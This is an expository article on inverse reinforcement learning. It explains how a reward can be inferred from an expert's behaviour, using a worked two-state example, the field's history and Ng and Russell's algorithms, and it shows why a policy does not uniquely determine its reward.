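# The goal of inverse reinforcement learning: explaining an expert's behaviour by a reward, and the alternatives

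## Rewards, policies and the problem of inferring one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour, and the name also covers the methods for solving it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward function, which gives each situation or action a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total score. An IRL algorithm takes the observed behaviour of an agent, usually an expert such as a skilled driver or pilot, and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

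The main practical motive for inferring rewards from behaviour is that rewards are hard to write. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of one car letting another merge onto a congested freeway. A designer could award +1 for every action that brings the two cars' speeds closer together and −1 for every action that drives them apart. That reward leaves out the gaps in front of and behind the merging car, and a designer who adds terms for those has to tune the terms against each other by trial and error. Recordings of people merging, however, already exist. Inferring rewards can also work at scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences, and improved the quality of recommended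 routes by 16 to 24 percent.

### Markov decision processes and the two-state example

Most work on IRL describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a discount factor and a reward. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, which is what "Markov" means. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward that arrives one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for each state and action. Some authors define it on states alone, which is the special case where the action doesn't affect the reward.

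A small MDP with two states, A and B, is enough to try out most of the ideas in this field. It has two deterministic actions, "move", which switches to the other state, and "stay", which keeps the current one. The agent starts in A, and the discount factor is 0.9. At each step the agent receives the reward of its current state, whichever action it takes. The true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. The expert chooses "move" in A and "stay" in B, so it reaches B after one step and remains there.

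### Policies and their value

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including states the agent may never visit. The expert's policy is "move in A, stay in B".

The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards it collects from a given start:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

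The value of a state $s$ under $\pi$ is the expected sum of the rewards collected by starting in $s$ and following $\pi$ forever, with each reward multiplied by 0.9 for every step of delay. Starting from B, the expert collects 1 at every step, so the value of B is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Starting from A, it collects nothing on the first step and then moves to B, so the value of A is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$.

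The action value applies the same idea to a single choice. It is what the agent collects if it takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

Under the expert's policy, "move" has an action value of 9 in state A. "Stay" has a value of $0 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$, because the agent spends an extra step in A before moving. In state B, "stay" has a value of 10 and "move" has a value of $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$.

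An optimal policy achieves the best possible value, $V^*(s) = \max_\pi V^\pi(s)$, from every state. A policy is optimal exactly when no state offers an action with a higher action value than the ones the policy uses there. The expert's policy is optimal because its actions have values of 9 in A and 10 in B, compared with 8.1 and 9.1 for the alternatives. Rawat and Rust point out that, unless actions tie, only one action in each state has the highest value, so an optimal policy normally involves no randomness. This is a problem when studying real people, who do different things in what looks like the same situation.

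Most policies fall short of the optimum, and the shortfall has a size. The suboptimality of a policy is the best achievable value minus the value the policy achieves, under the same reward:

$$\text{suboptimality}(\pi) = V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. With two states and two buttons there are only four policies that never randomise, and it is easy to work out all of them.

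| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Suboptimality from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in A, stay in B (the expert) | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Move in A, move in B | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.26 |
| Stay in A, stay in B | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Stay in A, move in B | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The two middle rows show why researchers measure the gap in value rather than counting the states in which a learner disagrees with the expert. "Move everywhere" and "stay everywhere" each differ from the expert in one of the two states, but starting from A, the first loses a little under half of the achievable value and the second loses all of it. Randomising can lose less than either. An agent that presses "move" in A only half of the time, and stays once it reaches B, has a value of about 8.18, a suboptimality of 0.82. Arora and Doshi argue on these grounds for scoring a learned policy by its loss of value relative to the expert, with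 both values computed under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so the measure can be used only in tests where the researchers wrote the reward themselves.

### Occupancy measures

The last piece of the formalism separates what a policy does from what it earns. The occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, defines it as

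$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the numbers add up to 1, so each is a share of the agent's discounted time. Starting from A, the expert spends a share of 0.1 on "move in A" and 0.9 on "stay in B". Under the policy that moves in every state, the agent alternates between the two states and spends about 0.53 of its discounted time in A and 0.47 in B.

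Nothing in this definition mentions the reward. To get the value back, multiply each share by the reward for that state and action, add up, and undo the scaling:

$$V^\pi(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

For the expert this gives $10 \times (0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 1) = 9$, as before. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value from the start under every reward. The two policies that stay in A are such a pair. Starting from A, neither ever reaches B, so what they would do there does not affect their value.

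### The forward problem and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find an optimal policy for an MDP whose reward is given. Rawat and Rust describe two classical ways of solving it. One starts with any guess at the values and repeatedly updates each state's value to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted next value. This always converges, but slowly when the discount factor is close to 1. In the two-state example, starting from zero, it takes 44 rounds to bring the value of B within 0.1 of the correct 10.

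The other method, policy iteration, alternates between computing the exact value of a policy and switching to better actions where they exist. Suppose it begins with "stay everywhere", which is worth 0 from A and 10 from B. Given those values, pressing "move" in A is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and "stay" is worth 0, so the method switches to "move" in A, which gives the expert's policy. A second pass finds no better actions, so the method stops.

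*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from a reward function to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that mapping. Many IRL methods propose a reward, solve the forward problem for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the expert's, and adjust the reward. Such a method may have to solve the forward problem many times for one inverse problem, and in a large MDP even one solution takes a lot of computation.

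An IRL method receives every part of the MDP except the reward. Amin and Singh (2016) call this the "environment" in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method also receives a record of the expert, either as a full policy, which is convenient for theory, or as a set of trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions), which is realistic. Recent work uses much the same set-up. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes known dynamics, an unknown reward and a set of expert trajectories. Some methods don't receive the dynamics either. Kang works from a fixed log of states, actions and next states, and notes that the missing rewards are what makes the problem inverse.

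A set of trajectories shows the expert's policy only in the states the expert visits. In the two-state example, one trajectory from A reveals the whole policy, because the expert presses "move" in A and then "stay" in B. If the expert always started in B, it would press "stay" forever, and no amount of data would show what it does in A. If the expert randomises, trajectories give only estimates of its action probabilities, and these estimates are poor for states it rarely visits.

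Inferring a reward from either form of record requires a model of behaviour, which is an assumption about how the expert's behaviour depends on its reward. The simplest assumption is that the expert is exactly optimal. The common alternatives, soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational policies, make better actions more probable but not certain.

### Where the question came from

Control theorists studied the problem of inferring a reward from a policy decades before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) looked for the criterion function or functions that make a given policy optimal under the constraints of a control problem, and found methods for some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance indices that make a given control law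 optimal. A control law corresponds to a policy and a performance index to a reward, though engineers usually write the index as a cost to minimise. Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with linear control laws, a single control variable and quadratic costs. For that class, an exact test determines whether a stable control law is optimal for at least one such cost, and some stable laws fail it.

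In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) complained that engineers tried one performance index after another until the resulting controller looked good, so that the real criterion was the engineer's judgement. They proposed to assume that a person steering a vehicle is optimising something, and to compute what that is from the person's behaviour. Their data were inconclusive. They also recognised that with a free choice of loss function one can make any control system "optimal", even an unstable one, so they proposed ruling out such definitions of optimality in advance.

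Economists came to the problem separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month which buses should get a new or rebuilt engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, and the actions were to keep the engine or replace it. The unknown objective included an unrecorded cost, the customer goodwill that Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down. From ten years of monthly records on 104 buses, Rust estimated the objective that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal. In a footnote, Rust describes this as solving the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, where one assumes the objective and derives the replacement schedule.

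In machine learning, the question dates from Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, and also argued that a reward transfers to a new environment better than a policy does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for finding one. According to Rawat and Rust, the economic and machine learning literatures have since converged on similar mathematics, although economists mostly want to predict how people would respond to changed conditions, while machine learning researchers mostly want to train agents.

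### What would count as success

The instruction to "infer the reward" doesn't include a test for whether a proposed answer is good. In the forward problem, one can compute the suboptimality of a proposed policy and check whether it is zero. In the inverse problem, the data contain no rewards to compare against, and more than one reward fits the same behaviour. Leike and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere always fits. A researcher therefore has to decide what the reward is for, and the literature contains at least five answers.

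1. The traditional goal is to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal.
2. Apprenticeship learning, the aim of Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to find a policy that performs about as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, whether or not the learner ever identifies that reward.
3. Reward transfer is the goal of finding a reward that still leads to good policies in a new environment, for instance one with different dynamics.
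4. A fourth goal, already present in Kalman's version of the problem, is to describe every reward that fits the behaviour and to leave the choice among them open.
5. The most ambitious goal is to learn what the demonstrator actually wants, including in cases where the demonstrator is bad at getting it.

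## The traditional goal: a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal

In its standard form, the traditional goal is to find a reward $r$ such that

$$\pi_E \in \arg\max_{\pi}\, V_r^{\pi}(s_0)$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $V_r^\pi(s_0)$ is the value of a policy $\pi$ from the starting state under the reward $r$. The arg max is the set of policies with the highest value, and the symbol $\in$ means that the expert's policy is one of them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) say that a reward that meets this condition "rationalizes" the expert's behaviour.

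Researchers still state the goal in much the same way. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) writes it as an inequality in which the expert's expected discounted reward is at least as large as any other policy's.

### One of the best policies, or the only one

Requiring the expert's policy to be optimal is weaker than requiring it to be the only optimal policy. In the two-state example, the true reward is (0, 1), with state A's reward listed first, and the expert's policy is the only optimal one from A. Under the reward (5, 5), every policy collects 5 at every step and is worth 50, so the expert's policy is optimal, but so are all the others.

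Some papers use the stronger property. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as a reward for which the expert is uniquely optimal. *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) requires the optimal policy under the learned reward to reproduce the expert's behaviour, which makes sense only if there is essentially one such policy. The difference matters for training an agent on the learned reward, because a reinforcement learning algorithm given (5, 5) may return "stay everywhere". That policy is optimal for (5, 5), but under the true reward it is worth 0 from A, where the expert gets 9.

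Some expert policies can't be made uniquely optimal. If two actions have the same effect in some state, no reward that depends only on the state can make one better than the other. A policy that randomises can't be uniquely optimal either, because the actions it mixes must be equally good. There is always a reward that makes the expert's policy one of the optimal ones, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, but that reward doesn't explain the expert's behaviour.

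### Why the zero reward gets a perfect score

The same goal can take the form of a maximisation over rewards:

$$\max_{r}\left[\,V_r^{\pi_E}(s_0) - \max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi}(s_0)\right]$$

The bracket contains the expert's value minus the best policy's value, which is the expert's suboptimality under $r$ with a minus sign. The expert's policy is itself one of the candidates in the inner maximum, so the bracket can never be positive. It equals zero exactly when the expert is optimal. (Many apprenticeship learning methods treat a difference of this kind as a game between a policy and a reward.)

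The reward (1, 0) gives the agent 1 for each step in A, the wrong state. The expert collects 1 on its first step and nothing afterwards, while an agent that stays in A collects 10, so the bracket is 1 − 10 = −9. Under the true reward, the bracket is 9 − 9 = 0, the highest possible score. A reward that is zero everywhere also scores 0 − 0 = 0, regardless of the expert or the environment. As Parr (2024) tells students in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, the zero reward is a solution for any policy.

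### The Ng-Russell condition

The argmax formulation compares the expert's policy with infinitely many others. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell replaced that comparison with a finite list of inequalities when the MDP has finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the whole policy is known.

Write the rewards as a vector $R$ and the values of the expert's policy as a vector $V$, each with one entry per state. Let $P_E$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ holds the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts in $s$. Let $P_a$ be the same matrix for an agent that takes action $a$ in every state. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

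$$V = R + \gamma P_E V \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = (I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}R$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists whenever $\gamma < 1$.

By the Bellman optimality condition, the expert's policy is optimal exactly when its action in every state has the highest action value, $R(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in a short proof, $R(s)$ is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison, and so does the factor $\gamma$. What remains is $P_E V \ge P_a V$ for every action $a$, in every row. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives the condition:

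$$(P_E - P_a)(I-\gamma P_E)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every action } a$$

Each entry on the left is how much higher the expected value of the next state is if the expert's action, rather than $a$, is taken in a given state. Every step of the derivation is reversible, so a reward satisfies the inequalities if and only if the expert's policy is optimal under it from every state. If the reward also depended on the action, the immediate reward wouldn't cancel out of the comparison.

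In the example, the expert is in B after one step wherever it starts, so both rows of $P_E$ are the same:

$$P_E=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad (I-0.9\,P_E)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&9\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the second matrix by $R$ gives $V_A = R_A + 9R_B$ and $V_B = 10R_B$. The action "stay" differs from the expert's choice only in A, where the inequality is $V_B - V_A \ge 0$. The action "move" differs from it only in B, and the inequality there is again $V_B - V_A \ge 0$. Since $V_B - V_A = R_B - R_A$, the whole condition reduces to

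$$R_B \ge R_A$$

The true reward (0, 1) passes. So do (0, 0), (5, 5), (−3, −2) and (0, 1000), while (1, 0) fails. If we plot $R_A$ against $R_B$, the rewards that pass fill half of the plane, so even complete knowledge of the expert's policy rules out only the other half.

In every MDP, more than one reward makes the expert's policy optimal. Martin, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a constant reward makes every policy optimal, and that a reward $R$ and its multiple $5R$ make the same policies optimal. Potential shaping, which adds a discounted difference of a function of the state to the reward, gives further rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

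Replacing $\ge$ with $>$ requires the expert's policy to be the only optimal one, which here means $R_B > R_A$. This rules out (0, 0) and (5, 5) but keeps (4.99, 5), which is nearly as bad in practice. Under (4.99, 5), the expert's policy is worth 49.99 from A and staying in A is worth 49.9. An algorithm that stops once it is within 1 percent of the optimum could therefore choose to stay in A, which earns nothing under the true reward.

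### Three algorithms for choosing among the solutions

Ng and Russell therefore kept optimality as a constraint and added a preference for rewards that separate the expert's policy clearly from its rivals. Their first algorithm, for a known policy and a separate reward for each state, solves this problem:

$$\max_{R}\;\sum_{s}\,\min_{a\neq \pi_E(s)}\big[(P_E-P_a)V\big]_s\;-\;\lambda\sum_s |R(s)|$$

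subject to the Ng-Russell condition and to $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$ in every state. For each state, the inner minimum finds the action that comes closest to the expert's, and the sum of these gaps is the margin. Doubling a reward doubles its margin, so without the bound $R_{\max}$ the margin could grow forever. The last term, with its adjustable weight $\lambda$, penalises large rewards and tends to leave only a few states with a reward other than zero.

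The problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly and without getting stuck in a local optimum. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, argue that this is a reason to return to the original formulation. Most later formulations are nonconvex, so their solvers can only search for a local optimum and may not converge. This is a serious drawback in neuroscience and psychology, where researchers may plan further analyses and experiments around the reward they infer for an animal or person.

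In the two-state example, each state contributes a gap of $R_B - R_A$, so the objective is $2(R_B-R_A) - \lambda(|R_A|+|R_B|)$. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the solution is (−1, 1) for any $\lambda$ below 2. Above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the solution is (0, 0), the zero reward that the margin was supposed to rule out. Zhu and colleagues prove that every such problem has a critical value of $\lambda$ at and above which the zero reward is optimal, and they recommend searching for a value just below it.

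The true reward (0, 1) is a solution only at exactly $\lambda = 2$, where it ties with (0, 0), (−1, 1) and many others. It becomes the solution for smaller $\lambda$ if the researcher also forbids negative rewards, an option Zhu and colleagues mention for when the researcher already knows that rewards can't be negative.

The second algorithm handles state spaces too large for a table, such as all the positions and speeds of a car. It builds the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are numerical descriptions of a state that the researcher picks in advance:

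$$R(s) = \alpha_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_d\phi_d(s)$$

Values are then also weighted sums with the same weights, so the inequalities remain linear in the unknowns. There are infinitely many inequalities, so the algorithm checks them only at a sample of states.

A more awkward difficulty is that the features may be unable to express any nontrivial reward that makes the expert optimal. Ng and Russell therefore replace the requirement that the expert be optimal with a penalty for violating it. According to Martin, a violation counts double. If the expert's action beats the closest alternative by 3 in some state, the objective rises by 3, and if it falls short by 3, the objective drops by 6. The weights stay between −1 and 1. The expert's policy may no longer be optimal under the selected reward, so the method no longer enforces the condition that defined the goal.

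The third algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it as a loop, which goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate from the recordings how much of each feature the expert collects, with later steps discounted. Do the same for a randomly generated policy.
2. Choose weights that make the expert's estimated value exceed the values of all the policies generated so far by as much as possible, again with a heavier penalty where the expert falls short.
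3. Solve the forward problem for the resulting reward, add the new policy to the list, and return to step 2.

For the two-state example, let the features be "in A" and "in B". Starting from A, the expert collects 1 unit of the first feature and 9 of the second. Suppose the initial policy is "stay everywhere", which collects 10 units of the first and none of the second. The expert's lead is $(\alpha_A + 9\alpha_B) - 10\alpha_A = 9(\alpha_B-\alpha_A)$, which is largest at $(\alpha_A, \alpha_B) = (-1, 1)$. Solving the forward problem for these weights gives the expert's own policy, so further rounds bring no improvement. The loop uses the same argmax formulation, but compares the expert with a growing list of policies instead of all possible policies.

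Parr says the original sampled-trajectory algorithm was not very practical or efficient but was an important first step. Swamy and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, later methods that also solve the forward problem in every round need exponentially more interactions with the environment as the task gets longer.

### How well the algorithms recover a known reward

Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on small problems where they had set the reward themselves. Shaz-5's repository, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, describes and reimplements the three tests.

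The first test is a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent travels from the lower-left corner to the upper-right one, and 30 percent of its moves go in a random direction. Shaz-5 recovered a reward close to the true one from a trained agent's policy. In the second test, a car has to reach the top of a hill and receives −1 per step until it gets there. The recovered reward, a combination of 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, captured the structure of the true reward. The third test replaces the grid with a continuous square, where the true reward is 1 in one corner region and 0 everywhere else. The sample-based algorithm produced solutions that Shaz-5 describes as reasonable.

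These results show that the methods can work, but the 5 × 5 grid is an easy test. Only one of its squares has a reward, as The Gradient notes, and a penalty on the total size of the rewards favours that kind of answer. The methods succeed there partly because of the expert's behaviour and partly because the penalty suits the problem.

Zhu and colleagues report results for a larger case, a 16 × 16 grid with five actions and a 10 percent chance of a random move. The linear program took 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the recovered and true rewards was 0.85, where a random reward would score around 0 and a perfect match 1. The optimal policy they computed for the recovered reward agreed with the expert's in 94 percent of states. The constraints force the expert's policy to be optimal everywhere, so in the other 6 percent, numerical error aside, the expert's action must be tied with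 another under the recovered reward, and the solver returned the other action.

The condition can also be too strict. Suppose an expert moves out of A on one occasion and stays there on another. Both choices can be optimal under a single reward only if $R_A = R_B$, so only constant rewards satisfy the condition. Zhu and colleagues had this problem in a 48 × 48 grid where a "greedy snake" chases a reward that jumps to a random cell whenever the snake reaches it. The snake's behaviour is inconsistent over the whole recording, and a program that looks for one reward is likely to return zero. They split the recording of 2,022 actions at the 48 moments when the reward moved, and applied the condition separately to each segment, only in the states the snake visited. In every segment, the cell with the highest estimated reward was the correct one. However, they had told the program when the reward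 jumped, and a researcher watching a real animal would have to work that out.

### Maximum margin planning

A later selection rule comes from a robotics paper, *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006). Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich wanted a vehicle to plan routes as a human would, using maps with features such as elevation, slope and vegetation.

Their rule demands a bigger margin over worse policies. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the total amount of each feature that policy $\pi$ collects, $w$ the weights of the features in the reward, and $L(\pi)$ a loss that measures how far $\pi$ departs from the demonstration, for instance the number of places it visits that the teacher didn't. The weights must satisfy

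$$w\cdot\mu_{E} \;\ge\; w\cdot\mu_{\pi} + L(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi$$

and among all weights that do, the rule selects those with the smallest sum of squares. A near miss has to look only slightly worse than the expert's route, and a terrible route has to look much worse. The zero reward fails this test, because with $w = 0$ the left side is 0 and the right side is positive for any policy with a positive loss. Since no set of weights may satisfy every inequality, the full method allows violations at a price.

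Suppose that in the two-state example a policy incurs one unit of loss, discounted, each time its action differs from the expert's. The rule's inequalities then reduce to $R_B - R_A \ge 10/9$, and the smallest reward that satisfies them is about (−0.56, 0.56).

For realistic maps, Ratliff and colleagues avoid listing the inequalities. They add the loss to the current reward, which makes bad routes artificially attractive, and use an ordinary route planner to find the best route under the sum. They then shift the weights towards the features of the expert's route and away from those of the planner's route, and repeat. In one experiment they trained on a single path drawn on a satellite image. When the path followed a road, the planner's routes in a new region kept to roads, and when the path ran among trees, they kept to the trees. In another experiment, with laser scans of terrain, they compared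 the method with a classifier trained to predict the expert's next step. The classifier was typically right 70 to 85 percent of the time, but its complete routes were poor.

Ratliff and colleagues use similar mathematics to Ng and Russell but have a different aim. They describe their method as agnostic about whether a real underlying reward exists. They use the optimality condition to get a planner to reproduce behaviour, and do not claim that the weights represent what the expert values.

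### The case for the goal

The best-known argument for looking for a reward comes from Ng and Russell. In a passage that Swamy and colleagues quote, they write that all of reinforcement learning rests on the presupposition that a task's reward, not a policy for it, gives "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of the task. The examples above give this premise some support.

A reward is often more succinct than a policy. In the snake's grid, a policy must specify an action for each of 2,304 cells, while the reward only has to specify one cell. When the target moves, most of the policy may have to change, but the new reward is as short as the old one.

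Assuming that the expert is optimal makes a learner more robust, because it can then draw conclusions about states in which it has never seen the expert. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* describes this assumption as a prior on policies that helps a learner generalise to unseen states. In the two-state example, recordings of an expert that always starts in B and stays there contain nothing about A. But if the expert is optimal and could have gone to A, then $R_B \ge R_A$, so unless the two rewards are equal, the right action in A is to move. A learner that only copies recorded actions can't infer this.

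One argument for learning a reward is that it can still apply when circumstances change. Parr gives the example of optimising the same reward on different hardware. A robot with longer arms can't reuse another robot's joint movements, but it might reuse the reward that describes what those movements were for.

Two arguments also support optimality as the test of a reward. First, anyone who knows the policy and the dynamics can check it without knowing the true reward. For the 16 × 16 grid, the check consists of 1,024 inequalities, one for each state and alternative action. Second, if the expert is optimal, the true reward must satisfy every inequality, so a researcher who discards all the rewards that fail can't discard the true one.

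### Necessary but not sufficient

A reward can pass this test without being the true reward, or even a useful one. For example, the reward (0, 0) passes, and an agent trained on it may do anything. More data would not help, because the calculation already used the expert's complete policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward.

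Selection rules produce a single answer, but the researcher supplies the information that singles it out. The rewards below all come from the same expert, with the same policy, in the same two states.

| Selection rule | Selected reward (A, B) |
|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's margin, bound of 1, $\lambda$ below 2 | (−1, 1) |
| The same with a bound of 100 | (−100, 100) |
| The same with a bound of 1 and no negative rewards | (0, 1) |
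| The same with a bound of 1 and $\lambda$ above 2 | (0, 0) |
| Maximum margin planning, without violations | (−0.56, 0.56) |

The preference for a wide margin is a substantive assumption. An exactly optimal expert behaves the same way whether B is worth much more than A or only slightly more, so its choices show which state is better but not by how much. A margin rule chooses the largest gap that the bound permits. If the expert's true reward were (0.99, 1), Ng and Russell's first algorithm would still return (−1, 1).

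How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. If an agent will act only in these same two states, every reward in the table except (0, 0) leads to the expert's policy, so any of them will do. Amin, Jiang and Singh acknowledged in 2017 that such heuristics had worked for learning from demonstrations, but they argued that when the reward is not identified, it is unclear how well and how safely an agent will perform if it uses that reward in other environments.

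## Why the expert's policy does not determine the reward

Even if a researcher knows the dynamics and the expert's exact probability of taking each action in every state, two things about the reward can remain unknown. The first is how much worse the expert's other options are. A perfect expert never takes them, so its policy doesn't show this, but a researcher can infer it from an expert whose mistakes follow a known pattern. The second is how an action's value divides between what it earns immediately and what it leads to later. Without further assumptions about the reward, a researcher can't infer this from any policy observed in a single environment, because potential shaping changes the division without changing the policy.

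### Potential shaping

From here on, the reward may depend on the action as well as the state. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and define a new reward:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

At every step the agent pays the potential of the state it is in and receives the discounted potential of the state it reaches. Whatever it receives for arriving somewhere, it pays back one step later, so over a whole trajectory everything cancels except the first payment:

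$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The value of every policy from the starting state therefore changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, and no policy gains on any other. The same thing happens to action values. Since the value of the next state falls by $\Phi(s')$,

$$Q'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s) + \gamma\mathbb{E}[V(s') - \Phi(s')] = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

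Potential shaping changes the long-term value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best by the same margin. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves optimal policies. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of −50 in every state adds 5 to every reward.

In the two-state example, let $\Phi$ be the optimal value, which is 9 in A and 10 in B. In A, the expert's action, "move", now earns $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$, and "stay" earns $0 + 0.9 \times 9 - 9 = -0.9$. In B, the expert's action, "stay", earns $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$, and "move" earns $1 + 8.1 - 10 = -0.9$. The new reward is therefore 0 for the expert's action in each state and −0.9 for the other action.

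The new reward doesn't favour being in B. It only penalises departures from the expert's policy, and an agent can maximise it without looking ahead. Yet every policy has the same suboptimality under it as under the true reward. "Stay everywhere", for instance, incurs a penalty of 0.9 at each step from A, a total of 9, and its suboptimality under the true reward is also 9. Every reward has an equivalent of this kind, because setting $\Phi$ to the optimal value always leaves 0 for optimal actions and a negative number for the rest. So a researcher who sees only the policy can't tell whether the expert wants to be in B or simply dislikes deviating from a routine.

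Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can remove this freedom. Shaping adds $0.9\,\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)$ to "move" in A and $0.9\,\Phi(A) - \Phi(A)$ to "stay" in A. These are equal only if $\Phi(A) = \Phi(B)$, so in this environment shaping a state-only reward produces another state-only reward only when it adds a constant. Kang gives the general condition on the dynamics. It fails, for example, when the agent must pass through a corridor of two states where its actions make no difference. A reward of 1 in the second state is then equivalent to a reward of 0.9 in the first.

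### Three models of behaviour

Any further ambiguity in the reward depends on how the expert's policy is assumed to follow from it. Most IRL algorithms use one of three models of this relationship.

The first model is exact optimality, in which the expert takes an action only if it has the highest optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ in the current state. If several actions tie, the model does not specify how the expert chooses among them.

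A Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,b)\big)}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is positive, and a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable expert. In the two-state example, the better action in each state is worth 0.9 more than the other. With $\beta = 1$, the expert is therefore $e^{0.9} \approx 2.46$ times as likely to take the better action as the other, so it takes the better action about 71 percent of the time.

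A soft-optimal expert maximises the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the expert's choice, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$. It is 0 when the expert is certain to take one action and about 0.69 when it tosses a fair coin between two. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. The solution has the same exponential form as before,

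$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V_{\text{soft}}(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

but with "soft" values that include the future bonuses:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{soft}}(s')], \qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the soft values in the example are about 12.41 for A and 13.41 for B. They exceed the ordinary values of 9 and 10 because of the entropy bonuses. The better action's value is again 0.9 higher than the other's, so the expert again takes it 71 percent of the time. The two noisy models give the same action probabilities here because the agent can reach the same two states from A as from B.

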